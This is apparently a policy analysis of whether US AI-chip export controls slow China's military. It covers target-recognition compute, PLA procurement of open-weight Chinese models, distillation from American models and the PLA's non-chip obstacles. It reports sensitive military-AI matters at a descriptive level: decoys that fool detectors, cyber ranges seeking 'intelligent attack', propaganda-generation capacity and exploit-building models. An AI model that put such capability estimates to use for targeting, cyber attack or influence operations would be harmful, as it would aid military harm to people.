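The accuracy of Shaya's own network fell from 97 per cent in familiar scenes to 23 per cent in new ones. Blacking out everything except the vehicle and its immediate surroundings raised accuracy in new scenes to 31 per cent, so the background had been causing some of the errors there.

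More chips would not have fixed this, because the training images of sand and bare soil included no vehicles under trees. One of Shaya's training runs on these simple scenes needs less than a minute of arithmetic from an A100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed, and a run a thousand times longer would still use the same images.

Armies also have plenty of images of their own equipment but few of the enemy's. Shaya tested a similar situation by training a network on images of most vehicle types at the test angle, but on images of a few types only from 45 degrees away. The network recognised those few types 9 per cent of the time, whereas the figure was 22 per cent when no type had images at the test angle. It mostly mistook them for types it had been trained on at that angle. A military recogniser with the same flaw might label an unfamiliar enemy vehicle as a familiar friendly one.

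Decoys work by exploiting a detector's reliance on patterns. An inflatable tank can have the outline of a real one, and a floating metal reflector can return as strong a radar echo as a ship. A second sensor may reveal the decoy, since an object that looks like a real target on radar may be too cold to look like one on an infrared camera.

Bad weather makes recognition even harder. Cloud hides ships from cameras. Radar sees through cloud, but rough seas produce echoes that can hide a small boat. The crew that took Liu and colleagues' images flew in light wind without rain, so the images can't show how well recognition works in a storm.

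Labelled radar images are scarce because aircraft time is expensive, the subject is sensitive and labelling takes expertise. Most collections have only a few thousand samples, according to *SARATR-X* (2024), which describes an earlier model from the same university. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, calls larger and less biased datasets crucial. A military has more data than academics do, but it can't easily collect radar images of an enemy's newest vehicles from every angle.

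### What the PLA wants to recognise

PLA units asked for software that tracks ships by combining data from several sensors, and for many tools to find submarines. Probasco and colleagues describe requests for tools to recognise submarines from sonar, improve torpedo homing and build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. Training examples of submarines are very scarce because the United States has only about 70, all designed to avoid being heard.

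Sonar also depends on water conditions, because sound bends where warm and cold layers meet, and a submarine below such a boundary can be hard to hear from above. PLA units therefore sought forecasts of temperature and salinity, and a baseline of normal ocean noise for detecting unusual sounds. They also asked for data storage and computing resources for this work, which is the clearest sign in the study that a task related to recognition strains the PLA's computers. But ocean forecasts can often run on ordinary processors, which the limits on AI chips do not cover.

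The space-related requests included software to work out which way a satellite is facing, predict what equipment it carries and detect changes in its orbit. Another called for satellites in low orbits to observe those in higher ones. Trackers follow only tens of thousands of objects in space, so this work probably needs few AI chips.

On land, units wanted to combine satellite, video and other images, see through camouflage and help missiles tell a target from its background. A missile has to do this last task with its onboard computer, so a national chip shortage matters little for it.

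According to the Reuters review of 2025, carried by BusinessWorld, Landship, the company that fits AI systems to military vehicles, claimed that its technology on Huawei chips could rapidly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft. The use of Huawei chips is easy to believe because a ship detector needs so little computing, but the performance claim comes from a white paper meant to promote the company's services.

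The second item is a June 2025 patent application from the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering for a system that detects targets in satellite or aerial images. The university said it had trained the system on A100s. A laboratory can train a detector on one old chip with software that anyone can download, so Nvidia's claim about military use of its restricted chips is unconvincing for this kind of work. Its spokesman told Reuters that such use would be "a nonstarter, without support, software, or maintenance".

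### Sixteen H100s for simulated signatures

According to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA laboratory requested 16 H100s in May 2025 to support "electromagnetic-characterization modeling" and "infrared-characterization modeling" using two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B.

This kind of modelling predicts an object's signature, which is what a radar or heat sensor would record from it. Researchers start with a three-dimensional model of an object, such as a destroyer, that includes its materials. For radar, a program calculates how waves bounce off each surface and which of them return to the sensor. For infrared, it calculates how the engines, sun and sea heat each surface. The researchers then add a background and noise. The resulting synthetic image needs no labelling because the researchers chose the ship.

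When real images are scarce, generating synthetic ones lets more compute partly make up for the missing data. Suppose the laboratory wants to show a ship from 720 directions in each of 50 states, such as with its guns turned or its engines hot. That makes 36,000 images. If each takes one chip a minute, 16 chips need about a day and a half. A more exact calculation that takes an hour per image would take them about three months.

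But simulated radar images are only as accurate as the model of the ship, and an enemy keeps details such as radar-absorbing coatings secret. Liu and colleagues note that simulated images also differ from real ones in background clutter, noise and how the target scatters radar waves. A detector trained on simulated images can learn these differences and then do badly on real ones.

The purpose of the language models is unclear, since they do not calculate radar echoes. They might write simulation code, prepare the inputs for thousands of runs or sort the results. Running both models would take only three H100s. Sixteen have just enough memory to retrain the larger model in full, which the laboratory may have planned to do, but two servers with eight chips each are also a standard order.

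Chinese chips could have run the models. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes Tianji, a military language model from the Chinese company DataExa. Its 130-billion-parameter version appears to need about six of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. The simulations may be a better reason to want H100s, because such programs often use 64-bit numbers for accuracy. An H100 can do about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with about 1 trillion for an H20.

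The request does not show that the chips arrived, that the research was for target recognition, or that it required H100s. A national shortage would be unlikely to prevent a purchase of only 16 chips, but a ban might if it deterred every supplier.

### What Chinese laboratories have published

Recent Chinese studies used very little hardware. In *SARATR-X-v2*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a general model for radar images on eight A800 chips at the National University of Defense Technology. They hid parts of about 320,000 images and trained the model to predict the structure of the missing parts, repeating this 1,200 times over the whole collection. If each image takes 100 billion operations, the figure used earlier for the ship detector, training would take the eight chips about 32 hours and use roughly one thirty-thousandth of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3.

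This method needs no labels, so compute and unlabelled images can partly substitute for labelled ones. With one labelled example of each vehicle type in MSTAR, Li and colleagues' method was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a version trained to fill in missing pixels. With more examples, the model scored 98.7 on MSTAR and 98.4 on ATRNet-STAR.

Such scores are a poor guide to performance in the field. The researchers used images from both collections in the first stage of training, and the backgrounds in MSTAR help a model identify the vehicles. In Shaya's tests, the earlier SARATR-X relied on the background even more than an ordinary network did, and it recognised only 17 per cent of vehicles in new scenes. Li and colleagues' new method may do better in new scenes, but high scores in familiar conditions cannot show that.

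The earlier model needed even less hardware. It had at most 89 million parameters, and its developers used eight GPUs, each with 24 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a high-end gaming card, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026).

Some Chinese researchers have worked on a much larger scale. *RingMoE* (Bi, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 14.7 billion parameters, developed mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and trained on 400 million images from nine satellites. A version cut down to 1 billion parameters scored 94.2 out of 100 on a test of finding ships in radar images. Li and colleagues' model scored 94.0 after training on about a thousandth as many images. The comparison is a little unfair to RingMoE, which also handles ordinary photographs and tasks such as estimating height. The test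 is also too easy to separate the best models, and it doesn't require them to tell a destroyer from a tanker.

Models that connect images with language are the natural next step, because an analyst could ask them questions. In *SARVLM* (2025), Ma, Lu and colleagues at Hunan University trained such a model on nearly 1.4 million captions of only 280,000 images. They produced many of the captions from templates such as "A SAR image of the [class]", using Alibaba's Qwen3 model to vary the wording. Such captions teach a model more ways to describe a ship but give it no new images of ships to learn from.

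### Searching a whole sea

Wide-area monitoring can need many chips, depending on the model. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometres. At a resolution of one metre, each square kilometre makes an image of a million pixels. The table shows the estimated computing needed to search all these images on H100s running at 30 per cent of peak speed. The estimates assume that the middle model divides each image into 3,900 patches and that the largest one uses 1,500 tokens per image.

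| Model | Time for one H100 to search the sea once | H100s needed to search it every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Small ship detector | 20 minutes | 1 |
| Image model with 1 billion parameters | 1 day | 26 |
| Image-and-language model with 70 billion parameters | 4 weeks | 690 |

The 690 chips are slightly more than the 550 that a headquarters with heavy agent use would need in the earlier example. But most of the sea is empty, so a sensible designer would run the small detector first and send only the images with ships to the large model. If one image in a hundred contains a ship, eight chips are enough. China's satellites probably can't photograph the whole sea in this detail every hour, so a shortage of fresh images would limit the PLA before a shortage of chips did.

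Video takes more compute. Running the 70-billion-parameter model on one frame a second from each of 1,000 drones requires about 700 H100s for as long as the drones are flying, and the small detector cannot reduce that much when every frame shows a town full of vehicles. A force short of chips could still use software on its drones to label trucks and tanks, but its analysts would have to watch more of the video themselves to work out, for example, which truck had stopped at the same bridge twice.

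## Do civilian AI models let the PLA benefit from compute it does not own?

The PLA already benefits from compute it does not own, because a unit that downloads an open-weight model gets the result of months of computing on somebody else's chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for nearly two months. The 16 H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025 would need more than 16 years to do the same work at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Copying the finished weights over a one-gigabit connection takes about an hour and a half. It is less clear how much the PLA loses when the United States restricts that compute.

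### The argument and its weak points

McFaul and Bresnick argue that Chinese companies, not the government, train the country's most capable models. Training them takes large numbers of advanced chips, many of them American, and the PLA then adopts the models. If all this is true, restrictions that slow the companies should also slow the PLA, even if the PLA never uses the restricted chips itself.

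The companies depend less on American chips than they did. DeepSeek used Huawei's chips in training V4, and McFaul and Bresnick note reports that Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, trains on them too. A company short of chips of every kind still trains less, so this does not defeat the argument, but it makes the effect of the controls depend on how fast Huawei's output grows.

The controls can affect only future models. Nobody can recall weights that a company has already published, so the PLA keeps whatever it has downloaded.

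The controls may even have helped the PLA, if the resulting chip shortage pushed Chinese developers to publish their models and so gave the PLA free access to them. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China commission (USCC), describes these developers as organised around publishing their models, but leaves open whether they prefer this or have adapted to the shortage.

Running a downloaded model still takes chips, and the newest models are very large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At half a byte per parameter, its weights fill the memory of 18 H100s, which in practice means three eight-chip servers. At one byte, they need five servers, which cost about $2 million at the prices smugglers charge. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*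 also puts the hardware for the most capable open models at millions of dollars. A large headquarters could afford that, but a brigade would probably use a smaller model.

### Which models the PLA has asked for

PLA units were interested in civilian language models before DeepSeek became famous. The table lists notices from the House committees' November 2026 report, as Prokerala describes them, and one that McFaul and Bresnick found.

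| Date | Models named | What the military buyer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for an office network, to adapt for local use |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range in Anhui province |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for developing a command system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software and agents on a network without internet access |
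| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range |

A cyber range is a closed network where staff practise attacking and defending computers. Both cyber-range notices call for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The second buyer may have copied the first one's specification, or the first purchase may have failed. Either way, the notices are evidence of lasting demand but not of a working tool.

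DeepSeek was the clear favourite in the 2025 tenders that Reuters saw. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, though it described adoption as "nascent". By 2026 buyers were naming several models together, or accepting either of two. A unit that can switch models doesn't depend on any one company, so to slow the PLA, the controls would have to slow every leading Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

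The clearest reports of actual use concern non-combat work by aircraft designers, military hospitals and offices that plan for mobilisation. According to the Jamestown Foundation, some PLA analysts are wary of going further because they worry that open models could expose code, leak data or let an enemy manipulate the results. The worry about manipulation is reasonable, since the American military can download the same weights and search for inputs that make the model fail.

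It is also unclear how much the developers help. The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but the article gives no evidence. The House committees said the visitors to Zhipu were associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which reportedly handles signals intelligence and cyber espionage. The latest visit was in August 2026, and the committees did not report what the visitors discussed. A developer's help would be valuable for adapting a model to secret data, but a PLA unit doesn't need that help to download the model.

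### Military-civil fusion, and who wins the contracts

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms, universities and technology into defence work. It grew out of an older policy that worked mostly in the other direction, with Deng Xiaoping encouraging state arms makers in 1978 to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy. Officials now use the term less often in public, but their goals for reforming the defence industry seem unchanged.

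*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines how far civilian suppliers have entered the PLA's AI market. It draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and focuses on the 338 organisations that won at least two. About three-quarters of these organisations were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of those vendors were founded after 2010.

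The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But their contracts were smaller, averaging about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies. In total, state-owned companies won $243 million and nontraditional vendors won $101 million. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and CETC, the state-owned company behind the Atlas drones, won 90. Only one nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

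The study is good evidence that young private firms sell AI-related products to the PLA, but much weaker evidence about the companies that train large models. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek-V3's training cost about $5.6 million, so an average vendor's contract would have paid for 3 per cent of it. A vendor that offers the PLA a language model for the price of such a contract has almost certainly built on another developer's model. That developer may not be named in the contract and may not know about it.

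This study, like the study of requests by Probasco and colleagues, leaves out secret contracts and defines "AI-related" broadly. Some vendors almost certainly have state ties they do not report. McFaul and colleagues also cannot tell whether the policy caused the pattern. The number of awards from May to December rose by a fifth between 2023 and 2024, so young firms may simply have seen a growing market.

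The vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions are not under American sanctions, which is the most important finding for export controls. The US government could blacklist more of them, but a new firm can download the same models and bid for the next contract.

### Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), wrote to the US commerce secretary about Nvidia's work with DeepSeek. The committee had obtained Nvidia records showing that the company's engineers had helped DeepSeek train models more efficiently by designing the algorithms, software and use of the hardware together. In an internal report, Nvidia boasted of how few chip-hours DeepSeek's V3 model had needed. Nvidia also proposed packaging DeepSeek's models as a product that businesses could easily run on Nvidia chips.

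Moolenaar argued that even Nvidia had been unable to tell that a civilian customer's work would end up in military hands, so a seller's promise that H200s will not serve military users offers little assurance. He did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly helping the PLA. The records date from 2024, when DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist and had no publicly known ties to the military. The letter called for strict enforcement of the H200 rule, even if that stopped the sales altogether.

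*Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that Nvidia replied by repeating its claims that the Chinese military has enough domestic chips and no reason to depend on American ones. Even if both claims are true, they don't address the letter's argument that the PLA had gained from a model trained on Nvidia chips, whether or not it bought any.

The letter overstates its case in two places. It describes DeepSeek as "now integrated" into PLA systems, but the Jamestown Foundation report it cites concluded more cautiously that adoption was only beginning. It also credits Nvidia with enabling DeepSeek's performance, without estimating how many chip-hours V3 would have taken without Nvidia's help. DeepSeek's engineers might have found many of the same savings on their own, a little later.

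The episode also shows that chip counts leave out part of what a supplier provides. If Nvidia's advice had cut training time by a fifth, it would have helped DeepSeek as much as 512 extra chips.

### Can anyone keep H200 buyers apart from the military?

IAPS's policy brief *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* argues that once a chip is in China, its owner can move it to another site or let a banned user log in from elsewhere, and the American exporter has no good way to find out. The exporter also cannot monitor what the chips compute or make sure that Chinese cloud companies check their customers.

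Better inspections might reduce these practical problems, but they would not stop the PLA from using published models. A company could buy H200s under a licence, keep every military user off them, train a model and publish the weights. It would have met the conditions described earlier, and the PLA could download the model the same day. Moolenaar seems to have seen this gap, because he asked in the letter for guidance that would prevent the kind of access the PLA had gained through DeepSeek.

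Limiting the total number of chips China has is therefore the only chip control that can reduce the PLA's benefit from civilian models. This control is blunt because it restricts all of China's AI companies to limit a benefit that goes partly to the military.

IAPS estimates that the rule would allow about 890,000 H200-class chips into China, raising the country's processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline. That percentage is plausible if the baseline is the chips China was expected to add in a year, but not if it is all the chips China owned. Even if each of the Huawei chips, A800s and H800s in the CSIS forecast counted as only a third of an H100, China's stock would have been equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, so 890,000 H200s would increase it by about three-quarters. That would still be a very large increase, but Beijing's own limits have so far prevented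 most of it.

IAPS also estimates that 100,000 H200s would let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month. At that ratio, 250 chips could serve the PLA's roughly two million members if they used the model as lightly as ordinary consumers do. H200 sales would therefore help the PLA much more through better models than through chips for everyday questions.

### How far behind are the models?

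The best Chinese open-weight models trail the best American models by between three and seven months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared benchmark scores on 3 December and put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

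The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the committee on China think it is no longer safe to assume even a six-month lag in that field. They cite an American developer's report from September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Differences in the tests could explain why this lag is five months rather than six to seven.

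None of these figures measures the delay that chip controls cause, because American developers also have more money, and Chinese ones might trail by a month or two even with unlimited chips. American companies have stronger unreleased models, so their actual lead may be wider than their products show.

Moonshot's release schedule is a better clue to the effect of the controls. The company usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed sources. A 12-month gap would raise the average age of the newest Kimi model available to users from about three months to six, and its age just before the next release from about six months to 12.

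This is a forecast for a complete cut-off, and Moonshot may find other chips. PLA units can also use DeepSeek or Qwen while they wait, although the same rule restricts the chips those companies can rent abroad. Moonshot's dependence on foreign data centres is still good evidence that the controls can affect a model the PLA has requested by name. US officials have also alleged that Moonshot used restricted Nvidia hardware and improperly extracted capabilities from American models to build K3 (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). Moonshot denies building K3 through such extraction.

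### Does a lag of a few months matter to a slow adopter?

A short lag between Chinese and American models matters least to a military that rarely updates its software. Suppose a headquarters installs the best Chinese model and keeps it for two years. On average, its model will be 12 months behind the best Chinese one. If Chinese models trail American ones by three months, the headquarters will average 15 months behind the best American model, mostly because it updates so rarely. A headquarters that updated every month would average three and a half months behind, almost entirely because Chinese models trail American ones.

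The PLA's pace in adopting new models seems to vary widely. The laboratory that wanted 16 H100s asked to use DeepSeek-70B about four months after DeepSeek released it, while the PLA was still collecting comments on its project for agents in May 2026, more than a year after R1 appeared. Open weights should make later updates quicker, since a unit with suitable servers can swap models without buying anything. Testing the new model and retraining the staff would then take most of the time.

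The effect of a delay also depends on the task. A six-month-old translation tool is still useful, and in Huang and colleagues' simulated air battles the older DeepSeek-V3 did better than two newer Chinese models. Delay matters more in cyber operations because the other side keeps changing its defences. If American companies use a new model to find and repair flaws in their software, a Chinese model that reaches the same level five months later will find fewer flaws left to exploit. Two of the six notices in the table concern cyber ranges, so even a short delay could put the PLA at a disadvantage in this area.

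### Learning from American models

Distillation lets a developer replace some of its own computing with another company's. The developer collects a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions, often including the reasoning that led to them, and trains a "student" model to produce similar output. The teacher's developer has already paid for the training behind those answers.

Training a model on another model's answers can take very little compute. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers translated about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used them to make 10,750 training examples for a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen. If each example had 2,000 tokens, one training pass over all of them would take 16 H100s less than half an hour.

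Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the resulting model still needs chips to run. Sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress, and both sides have an interest in the answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

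PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, has also trained a model on the output of a civilian one, according to a Reuters review, carried by AsiaOne, of more than 80 papers and patents. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to do the same job inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a program that monitors social media.

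These were not the best American models. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest of its generation. The papers show that military researchers can get useful training data from cheap models, but are weak evidence that the PLA has copied the abilities of the strongest ones.

Some of the other cases do not involve American technology. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and a group at the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar with target recognition for drones, ships and unmanned submarines. The teacher in such work can be the researchers' own larger model. Counting these papers with those that used OpenAI's or Anthropic's outputs exaggerates how much the PLA takes from American companies.

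The PLA probably gains more from distillation indirectly. If a Chinese company improves its model with American outputs and publishes the weights, every PLA unit that downloads the model gets the improvement without contacting an American company. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and monitors its service for violations. Such measures can make distillation slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, but they don't affect models already public.

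### Will China's best models stay open?

The PLA's easy access to civilian models depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, and some have commercial reasons to stop. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that Alibaba has begun to keep its most advanced models closed to charge for them, and that ByteDance has never opened its own. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* expresses doubt that the state would spend the billions needed to keep open models at the frontier.

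Beijing also has security reasons to curb overseas access to Chinese models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that officials had discussed the idea with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad). The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects the most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable.

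But there are also signs that Chinese models will stay open. Xi urged the industry to encourage open source in a speech the day after Kimi K3's release. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks openness has too many political advantages for the party to give up. It seems most likely that the very best models will be closed and slightly weaker ones will remain free.

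If Chinese companies stopped releasing their models openly, foreign users would be hurt much more than the PLA. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence, and Beijing could have a company install a closed model on a military network. The PLA would still lose some convenience, because a small unit or new vendor can now download a leading model without asking anyone, whereas a closed model would require an agreement with its developer and probably the developer's engineers.

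Such an agreement would also make the American ban on military users easier to apply. A company that delivers a closed model to the PLA is a military supplier, whereas one that publishes its weights openly has no particular military customer. If the US government found out about the agreement, it could refuse to let the supplier buy chips.

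## Do the limits slow the PLA overall?

The limits on chips probably slow some of the PLA's AI work, but they are unlikely to be its biggest obstacle. Before the first broad controls, Chinese military researchers complained mostly about data, networks and testing, and later studies also describe problems with people and politics. There is little public evidence that the limits have delayed any particular system, and nobody can observe how fast the PLA would have moved without them.

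### What Chinese researchers complained about

For the 2024 study of obstacles to military AI, Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles published from 2020 to 2022 and recorded the problems raised in the 59 that discussed barriers. PLA staff wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. They were writing for other Chinese specialists, so they had little reason to mislead foreigners. The table lists the problems they raised and what extra chips could do about them.

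| Obstacle | Typical complaint | Would more chips help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The PLA has no recent combat data and manages its other data badly | Partly, through simulation |
| Sensors | Chinese sensors trail the best foreign ones, and underwater sensors are too weak | Hardly |
| Networks | Drones and ships often cannot send their data to a processing centre in time | A little, if the drone can process it on board |
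| Standards | Developers build systems separately, in "scattered and chaotic conditions" | No |
| Testing | Nobody can test a weapon in every situation, and tests are expensive | Partly, through simulation |
| Trust | Users cannot tell why a model recommends an action | Hardly |

The complaints about data are the most specific. An article from the Dalian Naval Academy said that units still record some military data on paper and seldom digitise it, so nobody else can train a model on it. The PLA's exercises also lack the scale and intensity of combat. Some authors thought that even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because the enemy would be trying to deceive the sensors. They proposed methods that learn from few examples, partnerships with commercial data firms, and simulation. But some called simulation slow and expensive, and using it to make up for missing data can leave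 the PLA short of chips.

The articles rarely mention chips themselves. Some authors said weak computing made it hard to combine data from many sensors, and a few wanted China to develop its own semiconductors. But most of the articles predate the controls, and researchers who could still order an A100 from a local dealer had no reason to report a shortage.

Bresnick's method may also overstate some obstacles. Bresnick counted a recommendation as a sign of a problem because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but an engineer who calls for more research on networks may simply want funding for it. The study also leaves out complaints about staffing and operational concepts, and many of the authors it covers would not have known about secret systems.

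Later work supports this conclusion. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that PLA researchers see AI for command as a distant prospect and worry about political risk, bias, reliability and a lack of talent and trustworthy data. The RAND paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) identifies integration, the work of fitting AI into the rest of the force, as the key to the PLA's goals. More chips would do little for integration if two services' systems cannot exchange a target's coordinates.

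The study by West Point's Modern War Institute that gives the United States a "commanding" lead in military AI is less useful on this question, because it bases that finding partly on America's larger number of data centres. It therefore partly assumes that more compute gives a military advantage, which it would need to show. The Military Times article that cites the study also reports analysts' view that China is choosing its AI projects carefully and does not expect to match the United States soon.

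### People, politics and secrecy

*What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, warns that treating AI as a shortcut past the PLA's inexperience may hide deeper problems in training, campaign design and getting the services to fight together. If a planning tool recommends that rockets, aircraft and landing craft all arrive within ten minutes of one another, but the crews have rarely practised together, the plan will probably fail, however much computing went into it.

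Political pressure can also spoil the data. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that Chinese subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. If a brigade commander reports that 95 per cent of the vehicles work when the true figure is 70, software that plans an attack will include vehicles that cannot move. A larger model would make the same mistake unless it could check the figure against another source.

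The purges of senior officers probably make this worse, since an officer who fears investigation has more reason to hide bad news. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), published by Marine Corps University Press, expects the removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli and the continuing investigations of other generals to have an "immense impact". An article summarised on a Royal Australian Air Force website argues that China is relying more on AI to make up for its weakened command, while political pressure distorts the data the AI needs. If so, the purges increase demand for command software while reducing its quality.

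The writers Bresnick cites said the PLA's services had difficulty sharing data, and some complained that neither military organisations nor suppliers could see what data existed. Secrecy probably makes sharing harder. A navy recording of a submarine could help an air force laboratory train a detector, but only if the laboratory knows the recording exists and has permission to use it. Public sources don't show how often requests for such data fail.

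### How a shortage can be real without causing delay

When a project faces several obstacles, the one that takes longest to overcome determines its pace. Suppose a headquarters wants a tool that recognises enemy vehicles and proposes responses. It must get the chips and the data, which it can do at the same time, and then test the tool for a year. The table shows when the tool would be ready under four sets of invented figures.

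| Situation | Chips arrive after | Data ready after | Tool ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits, poor data | 6 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| No chip limits, poor data | 2 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Chip limits, good data | 6 months | 4 months | 18 months |
| No chip limits, good data | 2 months | 4 months | 16 months |

When the data is poor, the headquarters waits four extra months for its chips because of the limits, but the tool is not delayed. Once the PLA fixes the data, the same limits delay the tool by two months. The limits could therefore matter more as the PLA solves its other problems.

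The example leaves out that chips can also speed up the other steps. If more simulation cut testing from 12 months to nine, lifting the limits would save three months even while the data remained poor. The main obstacle also differs between projects. A laboratory looking for submarines may have plenty of chips but hardly any recordings. One that simulates air battles can generate its own data, so its main obstacle may be a shortage of chips.

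### The case that limits help

Supporters of the controls can argue that delaying the PLA is enough. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) calls the controls "a delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time. Bresnick accepts that smugglers will keep evading them and that many uses of computer vision don't need advanced chips, but expects the controls to hinder the PLA's efforts to combine sensor data, run language models and support commanders' decisions.

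On this view, the small budgets and short deadlines in PLA notices reflect a strategy of trying many cheap ideas and adding the ones that work to existing equipment. The PLA expects these small improvements to build on one another. A chip shortage would barely affect the trials, but it would matter when the PLA wanted to give a successful tool to the whole force, a stage that the public notices rarely show.

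FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues that export controls slow the Chinese military's adoption of AI for command, autonomy and target recognition. Smuggled chips tend to arrive in small, irregular batches, at high prices and without warranties or updates. This makes it hard to build a large cluster and harder to expand it, since the next shipment rarely matches the last. FDD concludes that Chinese developers can therefore try fewer ideas and must pay more to run their models.

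The mechanism is believable for companies that train large models, but FDD gives no example of a military system that was delayed. The claim is weakest for target recognition, because a few old chips can train a detector. The claim also fits less well with the later estimate that 750,000 to a million restricted chips have reached China. Irregular deliveries matter less to a laboratory that needs only one or two servers.

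Mulvenon (2025), in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the PLA's command systems need "vast amounts" of chips and that industry leaders are wrong to claim that the PLA can do without American ones. The PLA would need that many chips only for its most ambitious uses, such as giving AI agents to a hundred headquarters, and even that would take a small part of China's stock. Mulvenon also saw ample public evidence that the PLA was already deploying AI throughout the force, but the public evidence is ample only for requests, not for deployment.

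Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, also worries that advanced American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority. He explained how in an NPR interview, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026).

The procurement notices are the supporters' most direct evidence. McFaul and Bresnick cite them against the view that the controls will not affect the PLA's modernization. One notice requested a DeepSeek model for "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. But the limits may do little to keep the PLA from getting such a system if it wants one. Two H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model at 10 per cent of their peak speed could generate a million posts of 100 tokens each in about 20 hours.

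The evidence is stronger that the limits slow the PLA indirectly, by holding back the civilian models it adopts. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions. They might exaggerate to win subsidies from Beijing or looser rules from Washington. Still, the same complaint from several competing companies is better evidence than anything public about the PLA's own chips.

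### Could Beijing give the military first claim?

If chips are scarce, the Chinese state can decide who gets them, and it already tries to direct their use. Bresnick's 2026 article cites reports that officials have told AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference while considering H200s for advanced research. Officials have also told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers.

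If the PLA needed few chips, giving it priority would barely slow civilian companies. If Beijing had taken 2 per cent of the chips that DeepSeek used to train V3, the training would have lasted 58 days instead of 57. Taking 30 per cent would have stretched it to 81 days. A national shortage therefore need not leave the PLA short of chips unless its demand grows to a substantial share of the country's supply.

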